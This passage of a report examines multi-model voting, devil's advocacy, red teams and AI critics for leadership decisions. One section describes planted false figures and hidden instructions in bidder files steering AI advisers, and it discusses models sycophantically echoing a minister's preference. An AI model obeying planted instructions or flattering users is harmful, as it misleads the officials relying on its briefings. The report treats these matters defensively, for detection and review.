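The models may also have seen some of the outcomes in training. Spiro flagged 27 percent of the questions as likely cases, but excluding them barely changed the correlation. More tellingly, all three models overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

### Does a majority vote beat the best model?

In most of these tests, a majority vote did not beat the best single model, or beat it only narrowly. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions without internet access. A majority vote got 84.3 percent right, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5 percent. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 percent of the questions, but voting could not identify which one. When models failed, they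 chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

Manrique and colleagues attribute the poor vote to these shared errors. Weak models probably contributed too, since the two worst scored below 60 percent and their votes counted as much as Gemini's. The comparison is also a little unfair to voting, because the researchers learned which model was best by marking its answers, and an office that needs advice on a new question can't do that. The 15 models averaged about 75 percent and only four beat the vote, so an office that doesn't know which model is good at its subject would do better with the vote than with a model picked at random.

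Other tests also found little or no gain from combining models. Kohli's panel of nine scored 72.0 percent and its best member 71.8, and on two further sets of questions the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small models at marking answers right or wrong, and the best of its ten three-model panels beat the best single model by 0.06 points. In Hossain and colleagues' test, a majority vote of the three leading models was right 93.3 percent of the time, against an average of 92 percent for the models individually. If the three had made their errors independently, the vote would have been right about 98 percent of the time. On a second set of questions, about the safety of chatbot answers, the same three models averaged 71 percent and their majority vote scored only 68.

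Adding weaker but more independent models does not always make a group's answers more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to six leading ones, the effective number of independent models doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. The larger group's vote was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 90.0 percent for the six, but it did worse than the three best models from different providers. So advisers need to be competent as well as independent. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) shows that, in theory, if errors are correlated in a certain standard way, some risk of a wrong majority remains however many models vote.

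Some AI products have several models discuss a question before presenting a joint answer, which may make matters worse for the reader. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiment, three rounds of debate reduced the spread between answers by 93 percent but left the shared error essentially unchanged. In *SLMJury*, no debate outperformed its strongest participant working alone. A leader who sees only the joint answer misses the disagreement that could have prompted a check, so it is better to collect each model's answer before the models see one another's.

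### What people do with several answers

The studies so far tested models, but in practice a person decides how much weight to give the answers. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) ran an experiment with 348 online workers in Japan. Each participant made 50 predictions about one of three questions: whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed-dater would want to meet a partner again. They gave an initial answer, saw advice from one, three or five AI advisers with short explanations, and then gave a final answer.

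Three advisers were better than one in two of the three tasks. In the income task, final accuracy rose from 70.6 percent with one adviser to 73.7 percent with three, and in the dating task the median rose from 64 to 68 percent. In the reoffending task the number of advisers made no reliable difference. Five advisers were not reliably better than one in any task.

The advisers were decision trees (simple prediction programs) rather than chatbots, and each was right on exactly 35 of the 50 cases. GPT-4o only wrote the explanations. Tsuchiya and Baba chose trees that gave varied predictions, so people who consult three leading chatbots may gain less.

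How people responded depended heavily on whether the advisers agreed. The table shows what participants with three advisers did when they initially disagreed with the majority. The figures are percentages of these cases, averaged over participants.

| Task | Kept a right answer against a wrong unanimous panel | Kept it when one adviser dissented | Switched to the right answer of a unanimous panel | Switched when one adviser dissented |
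|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 21 | 60 | 90 | 46 |
| Reoffending | 42 | 75 | 54 | 31 |
| Dating | 32 | 65 | 59 | 37 |

When one adviser dissented, participants gave up a correct answer much less often (overreliance), but they also more often failed to adopt a correct answer from the advisers (underreliance). Part of this difference may come from the cases themselves, because the researchers did not assign dissent at random, and the cases on which the advisers disagreed probably differed in difficulty from the rest. When five advisers split three to two, participants' accuracy did not improve after they read the advice, and their confidence fell in two of the three tasks.

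*Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) reported a similar trade-off in earlier experiments. Online workers used an AI model's recommendations to decide whether film reviews were positive or negative. In the first two experiments, with 428 and 516 people, some participants always saw a second opinion as well. They accepted the AI's wrong recommendations less often but also rejected its right ones more often. In the first experiment, this left their accuracy about the same, and they took longer. It made no difference whether the researchers said the second opinion came from a person or another AI model.

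In the third experiment, with 336 people, some participants could ask for a second opinion. Those who asked relied less on wrong advice without rejecting correct advice more often, but only when the second adviser usually agreed with the first. Letting people choose may be better because they don't see a contradiction every time the AI is right. But people who choose to ask may be more careful than those who don't. Lu and colleagues compared them with similar participants who had no second opinions, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Leaders who trust a briefing too much may also be the least likely to ask for a second opinion.

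Both experiments differ from a leadership team's work because the participants decided alone and had no way to find out which adviser was right. If two AI systems give a minister different cost estimates for the depot, her officials can look for the assumption that caused the difference, such as an old price index, and check it. Disagreement should therefore be more useful to her than it was to the online workers, provided her officials have time to investigate it.

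Leaders also need to know how much disagreement to expect. Three independent advisers who are each right 80 percent of the time will all agree on only 52 percent of yes-or-no questions. When all three agree, they are right 98.5 percent of the time. When they split two to one, the majority is right 80 percent of the time, the same as a single adviser.

Larger panels look divided even more often, as Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) show mathematically in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*. They call a panel split if at least two advisers are on each side. With 20 independent advisers who are each right 90 percent of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, yet the panel splits on about 61 percent of questions. If each adviser is right more than 80 percent of the time, a correct majority is more likely than a split at any panel size. At lower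 accuracies, splits become more likely once the panel is large enough, which happens at 14 advisers when each is right 70 percent of the time.

A leader who sees her advisers split should consider the size of the majority, but she should not conclude that the advisers are incompetent. If 14 independent advisers are each right 70 percent of the time, the majority is right 93.8 percent of the time overall, but only 84.5 percent of the time when the vote is eight to six.

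The same mathematics suggests a way to check for shared errors without knowing the right answers. If three AI systems are each known to be right about 80 percent of the time on some type of question, but they almost never disagree, they are probably not independent. Sasahara and colleagues call this lack of disagreement a "dissent deficit". They warn that it can also arise when questions vary in difficulty or advisers vary in accuracy, so an office could treat it as a reason to investigate but not as a measurement. Their results are theoretical, and they have not tested how people respond to panels of different sizes.

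### Slant, planted content and forged messages

A second model can reveal a slant at one provider more easily than other kinds of bad advice, because anyone can compare two shortlists and see which supplier is missing from one of them. The comparison doesn't show which system is slanted, and a single omission could be chance, so officials would have to repeat the question and try it on other purchases. They would also miss a slant that both providers share. For example, they could easily miss language models' excessive optimism about share returns.

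Planted content is harder to catch because it can reach several models at once. If a bidder has published false cost figures for the depot, three AI systems may search the web, find the same page and report the same figure. A low average correlation between their errors in past tests gives no protection against this, because the bidder can cause them all to make the same error on the question that matters.

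Voting helps if the manipulation works on only a few of the models. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) proves the simple case: if more than half of the models still answer a manipulated input correctly, the majority vote is correct. It also reports that committees of models have made AI judging systems more resistant to prompt injections. Models may well differ in whether they obey a hidden instruction, so one of them might rank the bids normally and reveal that the others were manipulated. Voting is less likely to help against a false figure on a credible page, because a model can repeat the figure while working exactly as its developers intended.

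To get separate opinions in that situation, the office has to separate the sources as well as the models. One system could search the web while another, with search turned off, works only from documents that officials obtained directly. If the planted figure appears in only one briefing, somebody will ask where it came from. Officials can also trace the citations in both briefings to their origin, since five articles that copy one press release are a single source. This advice is based on how planted content spreads, not on an experiment with officials. It would fail if the bidder had put the false figures in the tender documents.

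Asking a second model helps catch some kinds of unintended error more than others. The second model is unlikely to misread the same row of a table or invent the same report, so comparing the two answers has a good chance of exposing these mistakes. The comparison is much less likely to expose a popular misconception, because both models may have learned it from similar training data.

Comparing answers from several systems often won't remove sycophancy either. A minister who pastes the same message into three systems gives all three the same hint about what she would like to hear, so three favourable answers may reflect her wording more than the merits of the depot. It would be better for an official to put the question neutrally to at least one of them.

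Asking several AI models does not protect against impersonation, since three models can all correctly confirm that the analysis attached to a forged email is sound.

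## Do devil's advocates and red teams improve decisions?

In most experiments, groups produce better plans when some members are assigned to attack the plan than when everyone works towards agreement. Someone who really disagrees is even more useful than someone assigned to disagree. Red teams are groups, separate from the planners, that attack a plan, an analysis or its assumptions before a decision. Many people admire them, but there are almost no controlled tests of whether they work.

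None of this research used AI briefings. A human critic is less likely than a second AI model to share the first model's mistakes, although a critic who has read the briefing may have absorbed some of them.

### Three ways to attack a plan

A devil's advocate is a person or system assigned to argue against the favoured option, regardless of their own assessment. Researchers often test a version in which a group splits in two. If a minister's team favours building a rail depot, for example, one half writes down that recommendation with the assumptions and facts behind it. The other half looks for everything wrong with it, such as a doubtful traffic forecast, and presents its criticisms without proposing an alternative. The first half then revises the plan, and the two halves repeat the criticism and revision until both can accept it.

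Dialectical inquiry begins in the same way, but the second half of the group must write a full counter-plan based on opposite assumptions. If the first half assumes that rail freight will grow, the second assumes that it will shrink, and might propose extending an old depot instead. The two halves debate, agree on which assumptions they still believe, and write a joint recommendation from those. Cosier, a management researcher, considers the required counter-plan the fundamental difference between the two methods. He suggests that criticism alone might bring the same benefits.

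The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the premortem in a 2007 article for Harvard Business Review. In a premortem, the team reads a finished plan, such as one for a new depot, and the leader asks everyone to imagine that the depot has opened and been a disaster. Each person spends a few minutes alone writing down reasons for the failure. They take turns reading out one reason each until the lists run out. Afterwards the planners decide which weaknesses to fix.

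### Results with students and managers

Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986), in *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making*, compared devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry with consensus, in which members discuss freely and look for a solution they can all support. Groups of business students worked on a company case. The groups that used either debate procedure produced better recommendations and assumptions than the consensus groups, and dialectical inquiry produced the best assumptions. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their group's decision more readily and were more willing to keep working together.

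In *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989) followed the participants most like real leaders, fast-advancing middle managers involved in strategic planning. Again, the debate groups made better decisions, but their members accepted those decisions less readily. That is a drawback for a cabinet or board, which needs people who lost the argument to help carry out the plan.

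Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, suggest that debate led to better decisions because it makes more use of what individual members can contribute. Groups that used either debate procedure produced better recommendations and assumptions than their average member did, whereas consensus groups did not. This is a modest standard, since a group could meet it by adopting its best member's plan, so the consensus groups' failure is a little worrying.

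Researchers disagree about which debate procedure is better. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, gave 25 groups a complex planning task and found that devil's advocacy produced better assumptions than dialectical inquiry, the reverse of the 1986 result. Devil's advocacy also took longer. *The Boundaries Extended* (1991) reports two business simulation experiments with business students and experienced managers. Dialectical inquiry left the simulated companies better placed for the long term than devil's advocacy or consensus did, and participants liked it best, which also contradicts the earlier finding.

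Some of the disagreement may come from how the experiments were designed. Schweiger and Finger (1984) found signs that the order in which people received the material affected the results, and questioned whether earlier researchers had set up either method properly. A team worried that nobody has considered the best option could choose dialectical inquiry, because it makes someone write down an alternative.

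Early experiments on devil's advocacy were often much simpler than a debate. In *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses*, participants read or watched a devil's advocate treatment and then produced strategies for a company in a case study. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that individuals exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than those who were not. This supports giving a minister a written critique along with a proposal, but it is weaker evidence on whether her deputy can criticise the proposal to her face.

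### Why a real dissenter does more

Authentic dissent is disagreement from someone who holds the opposing view. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared it with devil's advocacy, using identical arguments for both, in an experiment she describes in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Each participant considered a compensation case and read arguments that the researchers had written but attributed to other members of her group. On the first ballot she learned that two others shared her preference for a low award. For some participants, a third person, B, also agreed. For others, B argued for a high award, either because he believed in it or because the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate.

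Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. The researchers counted these thoughts and separated the participants' own ideas from paraphrases of what they had read. The devil's advocate seemed mainly to prompt thoughts that supported the participant's original view, while authentic dissent led to more varied thinking.

People might have reacted differently to the devil's advocate because they did not know what he believed. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, therefore compared an authentic dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one known to agree with the position he argued, one known to disagree with it, and one whose opinion was unknown. The authentic dissenter did better than all three on the quantity and quality of solutions participants produced.

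The advocate who agreed with his assigned position was a real dissenter, but he apparently did less good once others knew he had also been assigned the role. A chair who hears that the finance director opposes the depot should therefore let her argue against it in her own name. Appointing her devil's advocate would give everyone else a reason to discount her objections.

An assigned critic can strengthen a group's first view in at least two ways. People rehearse their own arguments when they answer objections, and after answering them all, they may feel they have examined both sides. They also have less reason to reconsider if they think the critic is only doing a job. Nemeth says in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that people can't argue with someone who is pretending. She adds that a sincere challenge to a unanimous majority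 frees others to think for themselves, even if the challenger is wrong.

Some evidence suggests that devil's advocates make groups overconfident, but it is limited. Participants in the compensation experiment listed more thoughts in favour of their first view, but this doesn't show that they became surer of it or made worse decisions. They also read prepared arguments, whereas a leadership team can question a critic and has to keep working with that person. The experiments better support the narrower claim that authentic dissent stimulates more thought than a devil's advocate does.

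Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, tested real disagreement and devil's advocacy with 201 employees and managers from companies and public organisations, split into 67 groups of three. In some groups, all three members had privately preferred the same option, while in others one member had preferred a different one. Some groups of each kind used devil's advocacy. The researchers then looked at whether groups mainly sought information supporting the option they already preferred.

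Real disagreement prevented this one-sided search for information more effectively than devil's advocacy did. Confidence helped to explain the result, since less confident groups searched more evenly. The participants resembled a leadership team more than those in most studies, but the experiment measured which information groups wanted, and a balanced set of documents doesn't guarantee a good decision.

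De Dreu and Weingart cite another experiment, by Schulz-Hardt, Mayer and Frey, in which teams made better decisions when their members began with different preferences. But when De Dreu and Weingart pooled results from many teams, they found that teams that disagreed more about the task tended to perform worse. It is unclear which caused which, since failing teams have more to argue about. Still, workplace teams have histories and rivalries that laboratory groups lack, so a leader can't assume that more conflict is always better.

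A chair can find authentic dissent by asking members for their preferences privately before the discussion and inviting whoever disagrees with the majority to speak early. If nobody disagrees, she can invite an outsider who does. If neither is possible, a devil's advocate is probably better than nothing. The role also gives a junior official permission to criticise the minister's favourite project, a benefit that experiments with strangers of equal rank can't measure.

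A premortem avoids the problem of a lone critic by asking everyone to criticise the plan at once. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) had 178 people evaluate a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic, and found that a premortem reduced their confidence in the plan more than listing its pros and cons or only its cons. But lower confidence is an improvement only if people were overconfident. David Mandel and Alan Barnes found that Canadian intelligence analysts were underconfident across more than 2,000 forecasts, and a premortem might have made analysts like them more so. To test whether premortems improve decisions, researchers need to score the decisions rather than count the worries a team produces, because people can imagine a disaster when asked.

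### How red teams work

Governments use the term "red team" in two senses. The US government's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009), a handbook for intelligence analysts, uses it for people who imitate an adversary, for example by drafting the memo a foreign leader might write before deciding whether to attack. The US Joint Staff's *Command Red Team* (2016) uses it for a group that challenges its own commander's plans. The second sense is the more useful model for a minister or a board.

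The military handbook recommends a small core team trained in critical thinking, which brings in specialists when a plan requires them. The team should answer to the commander or the chief of staff, because if it worked for the head of planning it would have to criticise its own boss. In the depot case, the red team should report to the permanent secretary rather than the director of infrastructure. It also has to start before the minister announces the depot, because after that the planners will have strong reasons to defend the plan and no time to change it.

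Most of the evidence for red teams consists of case histories. In Millennium Challenge, an American war game in 2002, the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper commanded the enemy force. He used motorcycle messengers to avoid electronic surveillance and sank much of the American fleet in a surprise attack. The organisers then refloated the ships and restricted what he could do. People usually cite the exercise as an argument for red teams, but it also shows that an organisation can set one up and then disregard what it finds.

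Outside critics can also be wrong. In 1976 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) let a group of outside experts called Team B challenge its estimates of Soviet military power. Team B concluded that the CIA had underestimated the threat, but several of Team B's claims later proved exaggerated. Most of its members already took a hard line on the Soviet Union, so they were authentic dissenters but also strongly biased.

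Case histories can show how red teams succeed or fail, but not how often. People write about plans that a red team saved, but seldom about sound plans that it delayed or flaws that an ordinary review would have caught anyway. Very few controlled studies compare red teams with ordinary reviewers.

### Do structured analytic techniques help?

Researchers have done more to test structured analytic techniques, which are step-by-step procedures, such as devil's advocacy, that red teams and intelligence analysts use to challenge their own thinking. A 2004 law requires American intelligence agencies to use such methods, but RAND's *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* observes that the agencies have promoted them strongly and made little effort to assess them.

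The analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) is a well-known technique that the CIA veteran Richards Heuer designed to stop analysts from looking only for evidence that supports their favourite explanation. An analyst lists all the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, and marks how consistent each piece of evidence is with each explanation. She sets aside evidence that fits all the explanations equally well. She chooses the explanation with the least evidence against it, checks how far her conclusion depends on a few pieces of evidence, and notes future events that would show it to be wrong.

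Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, tested the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) with 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation, who had an average of 14 months' experience. A randomly chosen half received a half-day of training in ACH and instructions to use it, and the other half worked without it. All had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man probably belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and had 12 pieces of evidence about the man, such as his language, with figures for how common each was in each tribe.

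Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability using evidence, gives the correct answer. An explanation's final probability is proportional to its starting probability multiplied by how well it predicts the evidence. Dividing the final probability by the starting one therefore shows how strongly the evidence favours each tribe.

| Tribe | Share of population | Probability after the evidence | Second figure ÷ first |
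|---|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 8% | 1.6 |
| Bango | 20% | 15% | 0.75 |
| Conda | 30% | 46% | 1.5 |
| Dengo | 45% | 31% | 0.7 |

The evidence favours Acanda and Conda about equally, but Conda is the right answer because six times as many people belong to it. Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) has no step for considering base rates like these, so an analyst could follow it perfectly and still choose Acanda.

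The results were disappointing for ACH. Some totals for the untrained group are below 25 because some people left too little written work to judge.

| | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Used the tribes' population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Considered which evidence best separated the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked how far the conclusion depended on assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
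| Scored the evidence consistently | 1 of 25 | 4 of 9 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own analysis | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

The analysts trained in Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) were more careful in some respects but hardly more accurate. They scored 36 percent, compared with 33 percent for analysts without the training and 25 percent expected from random guessing. The experiment had too few people to rule out that ACH raised or lowered accuracy by 20 points or more. Its evidence about consistency is more troubling, because people adopt a formal method partly so that others can follow their reasoning.

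Many of the trained analysts also did not follow the method. Only five relied solely on evidence against each tribe, while 19 added up the evidence for and against. Dhami and colleagues think the analysts' own approach was better because it doesn't discard relevant information. The experiment may therefore be a better test of ACH as people use it than of ACH as Heuer wrote it, but a ministry that buys a training course will get the version people use.

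*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) examined probability estimates from the same research with British analysts, so it is not fully independent evidence. ACH did not improve the estimates and made some of them worse. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 percent did improve them, as did averaging the estimates of several analysts. Averaging costs far less than a training course, but it works only if the analysts reach their estimates separately.

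Real evidence is rarely as reliable as it was in the tribe task, so Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, gave 227 people evidence of varying reliability. Those who used ACH were no better than the others at giving logically consistent probabilities. Most earlier tests were too small to be conclusive. The most encouraging, a 2008 experiment by Lehner and colleagues with 24 people, found that ACH reduced one-sided reading of the evidence, but only among people with no experience of analysis.

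Chang, Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Restructuring Structured Analytic Techniques in Intelligence*, give two reasons why such methods may disappoint. Most push in one direction, for example against overconfidence, and can overcorrect people who didn't have that bias. Dividing a judgment into many small ones also gives people more chances to be inconsistent. An analyst who uses Analysis of Competing Hypotheses on four explanations and 12 pieces of evidence has to make 48 ratings, and the handbook doesn't define exactly what "consistent" means. In decision hygiene generally, breaking a judgment into parts reduces noise only if people can rate the parts reliably.

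In *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, Gustafson defends structured techniques. He argues that analysts work from partial signals in areas where deception is common, and that intuition alone leaves them open to well-known biases. Dhami and colleagues reply that if analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) doesn't help when all the facts are available, there is little reason to expect it to help when facts are missing or false.

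That reply is not quite enough. The tribe task named all four possible answers, and 48 of the 50 analysts considered them all, so it couldn't show whether ACH helps people think of explanations they would otherwise have missed. That may be its main value in real work, but defenders have little evidence that it helps in this way.

Coulthart (2015), in *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, was more favourable. He reviewed earlier research, found moderate to strong evidence for ACH, brainstorming and devil's advocacy, and concluded that conflict tends to improve analysis. The larger tests of ACH came later and carry more weight. He also found that weighing evidence seemed to matter more than looking for evidence against a hypothesis, which fits what the British analysts chose to do. In his survey of 80 analysts at one American agency, a third said they never used structured techniques.

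Some supporters believe that ACH is most useful in groups, where the table shows colleagues which piece of evidence they disagree about. This is plausible but untested. In an experiment that Dhami and colleagues review, nine groups of three students all used ACH. One-sided reasoning persisted in every group and was stronger in those whose members began with similar beliefs. A leadership team would probably gain more from including someone with a different view than from improving the table.

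### When the plan rests on an AI briefing

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a red team improves decisions based on AI briefings, so what such a team should attack has to be inferred from how AI advice goes wrong. An ordinary red team might attack only the plan and accept the briefing, the weakest part, without examining it.

The red team should first obtain the full conversation with the AI system, including the exact question someone asked. "Set out the case for a new depot" and "What is the cheapest way to handle this freight?" will produce very different briefings. To catch sycophancy, a member who doesn't know the minister's preference could ask again in neutral words and see whether the recommendation changes.

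Next, the team should trace the few figures the recommendation depends on back to the original documents. This should expose many unintended errors. To catch manipulated advice, members also have to ask who could have altered those documents and check any file from a bidder for hidden instructions. This takes time, so it makes sense to start with the figure that would reverse the decision if it were wrong.

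Missing options are harder to notice, because a briefing may be entirely accurate and still leave out the best alternative. Some members of the red team could list their own options before they read the briefing, then compare their list with the options it gives. Half the team could go further and prepare a plan that the AI system did not suggest, which is a form of dialectical inquiry. Withholding the AI's written reasons from these members may also help, because the evaluators in Lane and colleagues' experiment followed AI recommendations more often when they came with a rationale.

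Finally, the team should ask who gains from the conclusion, which might be a bidder, the provider, or the official who wrote the question. Almost any recommendation benefits somebody, so a motive doesn't prove the advice is wrong, but it can help the team decide what to check more closely. If the briefing favours one supplier, for instance, members could check whether that supplier wrote the sources.

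Even a thorough red team can miss a forged message. It can also raise so many false alarms that leaders stop listening. A ministry could measure both kinds of mistake by planting known errors in old AI briefings and randomly assigning the briefings to a red team or to ordinary reviewers with the same amount of time. It would then count the errors each group found and the correct statements each group wrongly rejected.

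## Can an AI system serve as the devil's advocate?

An AI system can do part of a devil's advocate's job by producing objections on demand and getting a group to discuss a question for longer. There is much less evidence that its objections improve decisions. In the most encouraging experiment, groups with an AI facilitator chose correctly far more often than groups without one. But the facilitator also summarised the discussion and prompted quiet members, so nobody knows how much its objections contributed.

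The main attraction of an AI critic is that it has no career to protect. A junior official who criticizes the minister's rail depot may worry about her next posting. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which people who played devil's advocate worried about whether the group would still accept them. An AI critic is also cheap and available at any hour. Professional facilitators in the United States typically charge $1,500 to $3,000 a day, according to *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026).

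An AI critic also lacks the conviction, standing and accountability that make human dissent effective. Authentic dissent stimulates more thought than dissent from someone assigned the role. Colleagues can ignore an AI without offending anyone, and no parliamentary committee can call it to explain its objections if they stop a good project. Although it has no superior to fear, it may still soften its objections out of sycophancy if the minister writes the instructions herself and makes her preference plain.

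### Arguing against the AI or against the majority

In what they call a first attempt, Chiang and colleagues tested AI critics with 350 online workers in 120 groups, mostly of three. The groups predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each person made a prediction, saw one from an AI system called RiskComp, discussed the case by text and predicted again. The majority's final prediction counted as the group's decision.

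The researchers deliberately gave RiskComp a weakness by leaving Black defendants with fewer than ten previous offences out of its training data. In the experiment, its predictions were correct for 37.5 percent of these defendants and 62.5 percent of the others.

The critic was a separate system that ran on GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. In some groups it argued against RiskComp's prediction, and in others against the majority's first prediction. One version only posted three short criticisms at the start. An interactive version kept responding. It checked each message people posted and challenged the person's reasoning if the message both analysed the case and supported the position under attack.

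Whether a devil's advocate challenges the AI or the majority matters most when the two disagree. Suppose the AI, RiskComp, predicts that a defendant will reoffend and most of the group thinks he won't. Challenging RiskComp then supports the group. A conventional devil's advocate challenges the majority instead, and because the question is yes-or-no, that means arguing for RiskComp's answer. It can therefore push the group towards AI advice that the group was right to doubt.

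Only the interactive critic of RiskComp reliably improved accuracy, by 0.135 standard deviations, which is probably no more than about 7 percentage points. Chiang and colleagues treat this as more appropriate reliance on the AI, but when they measured overreliance separately, none of the critics reliably reduced it. The critic that posted only opening criticisms of RiskComp may have made groups accept more of RiskComp's correct recommendations, though that result was borderline. Critics of the majority did not reliably change accuracy, overreliance or underreliance.

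Even the gain in accuracy is uncertain. The researchers compared each of four critics with no critic on three measures, so one result that only just passes the usual statistical test could easily be luck. The gain also came mainly from the kinds of defendants RiskComp had been trained on. On unfamiliar kinds, where RiskComp was usually wrong, the critic did not reliably protect against its errors.

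A better AI adviser would also make the critic's job harder. A critic that always opposes the AI will attack right recommendations as well as wrong ones. Suppose a group would otherwise accept every recommendation on a series of yes-or-no questions. If the AI is right a share p of the time, the critic improves accuracy only if

share of wrong recommendations it gets the group to reject ÷ share of right recommendations it gets the group to reject > p ÷ (1 − p)

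RiskComp was right about 56 percent of the time overall, so to do more good than harm, the critic had to be more than about 1.3 times as effective against its wrong recommendations as against its right ones. With an AI adviser that is right 90 percent of the time, the critic would have to be more than nine times as effective. Results from a poor adviser may therefore not hold for a more accurate one.

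Groups with RiskComp's interactive critic did best and wrote about 200 words more than groups with no critic, but they gave their own performance the lowest rating of any condition. They also rated their teammates' information as less useful, at 3.8 out of 5 compared with 4.4. A minister who relied on her team's opinion of an AI critic might drop one that was helping.

### A facilitator that summarises, prompts and objects

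*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) used a hidden profile, a task in which members can identify the best answer only by pooling facts that each holds alone. Online workers in 138 groups of three were asked to choose the best of three candidates for a university post. Each candidate had ten ratings, and the best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings. All members saw the same four ratings per candidate, and each saw two more that the others did not. The table shows how many exceptional ratings each person could see.

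| | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Second member | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Third member | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| All members together | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Candidate A was the right choice, but two of the three members had good reason to prefer someone else. The three discussed the candidates by text for at least five minutes and then voted separately. Each earned a $1.50 bonus if all three voted for A.

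The researchers randomly assigned a third of the groups to work without AI. Another third had a shared AI facilitator whose messages everyone saw, and in the rest each member had a private one. Whenever a new message appeared, GPT-5 gave three possible actions a score from 0 to 100 for how helpful each would be at that moment:

- A summary scored higher when several topics were running in parallel or people were repeating themselves.
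- A prompt to a quiet member scored higher when one or two people dominated.
- An objection scored higher when members agreed quickly without exploring alternatives, and lower if they were already disagreeing or had just had an objection.

If the highest score was above 70, GPT-5 wrote a message of under 75 words. When the message was an objection, GPT-5 was instructed to state the emerging consensus, pick a rival candidate and give strong reasons for that candidate. If somebody had posted in the meantime, the system discarded the message and scored the conversation again.

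All three members voted for the right candidate in 15 of the 46 groups without AI (32.6 percent), and in 26 of 46 groups (56.5 percent) with either kind of facilitator. The true gain could be considerably smaller or larger, but a difference this large is unlikely to be chance.

The experiment cannot show how much of this came from the objections. Almost everyone received a summary, while 76 percent of participants with a shared facilitator and 56 percent of those with a private one received objections. The two versions did equally well, so there is no sign that more objections helped, but the versions also differed in other ways. To find out, researchers would have to give some groups only summaries, others only prompts and others only objections.

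The facilitator may also have helped people agree as much as it helped them reason. Córdova and colleagues treated a group as correct only if its vote was unanimous, so two votes for A and one for B counted as a failure. Facilitated groups posted nearly 60 percent more messages expressing agreement with a choice, and were more likely to vote unanimously. In 11 facilitated groups, no member had seen enough facts to make A the clear winner, yet six of these groups chose A. Only one of eight such groups without AI did. The samples are small, but the results suggest that better sharing of facts does not explain the whole gain. Help in reaching agreement would harm a leadership team that has settled on the wrong option.

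The facilitator did not know the candidates' ratings, which makes the result more impressive. But its instructions listed which topics each member had private information about, so it could ask the right person about teaching or funding. In a real meeting nobody has such a list. A permanent secretary could supply part of one by telling the system which directors are responsible for costs, traffic forecasts and planning law.

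### Why another AI facilitator made no difference

Alsobay and colleagues also used a hidden profile. They gave 281 groups of five people ten minutes to choose a city for a sporting event. Each group had either no help, a one-time reminder to share information, an untrained human facilitator, or an AI facilitator running on GPT-4o.

The AI facilitator got groups to mention about three more of the 30 available facts than unaided groups did. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61 percent of the groups with the AI facilitator, compared with 39 percent of unaided groups. But only 23 percent of the groups with the AI facilitator chose the best city, compared with 31 percent of unaided groups and 30 percent of those with a human facilitator. These differences in choosing the best city may well be due to chance.

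The groups often had the facts they needed but failed to use them. If the groups with an AI facilitator had added up the good and bad points they mentioned, 63 percent of them would have chosen the best city.

| | Alsobay and colleagues | Córdova and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Members' own facts favoured | The same wrong city | Three different candidates, one of them right |
| Rule for the best option | None given; members weighed good and bad points | Most exceptional ratings |
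| AI's objections | None | When members agreed too quickly |
| AI's timing | Every 90 seconds, and when addressed | When a message seemed useful |
| AI knew who held which kind of fact | No | Yes |
| Bonus for the right answer | No | Yes |

The two experiments differ in too many ways, including group size and AI model, to credit the better result to the objections, even though objections are meant to stop a group from settling on its first favourite. The members' starting preferences explain the result at least as well. In the hiring task, the three members disagreed from the start and one already favoured the right candidate, while in the city task everyone's information pointed to the same wrong choice.

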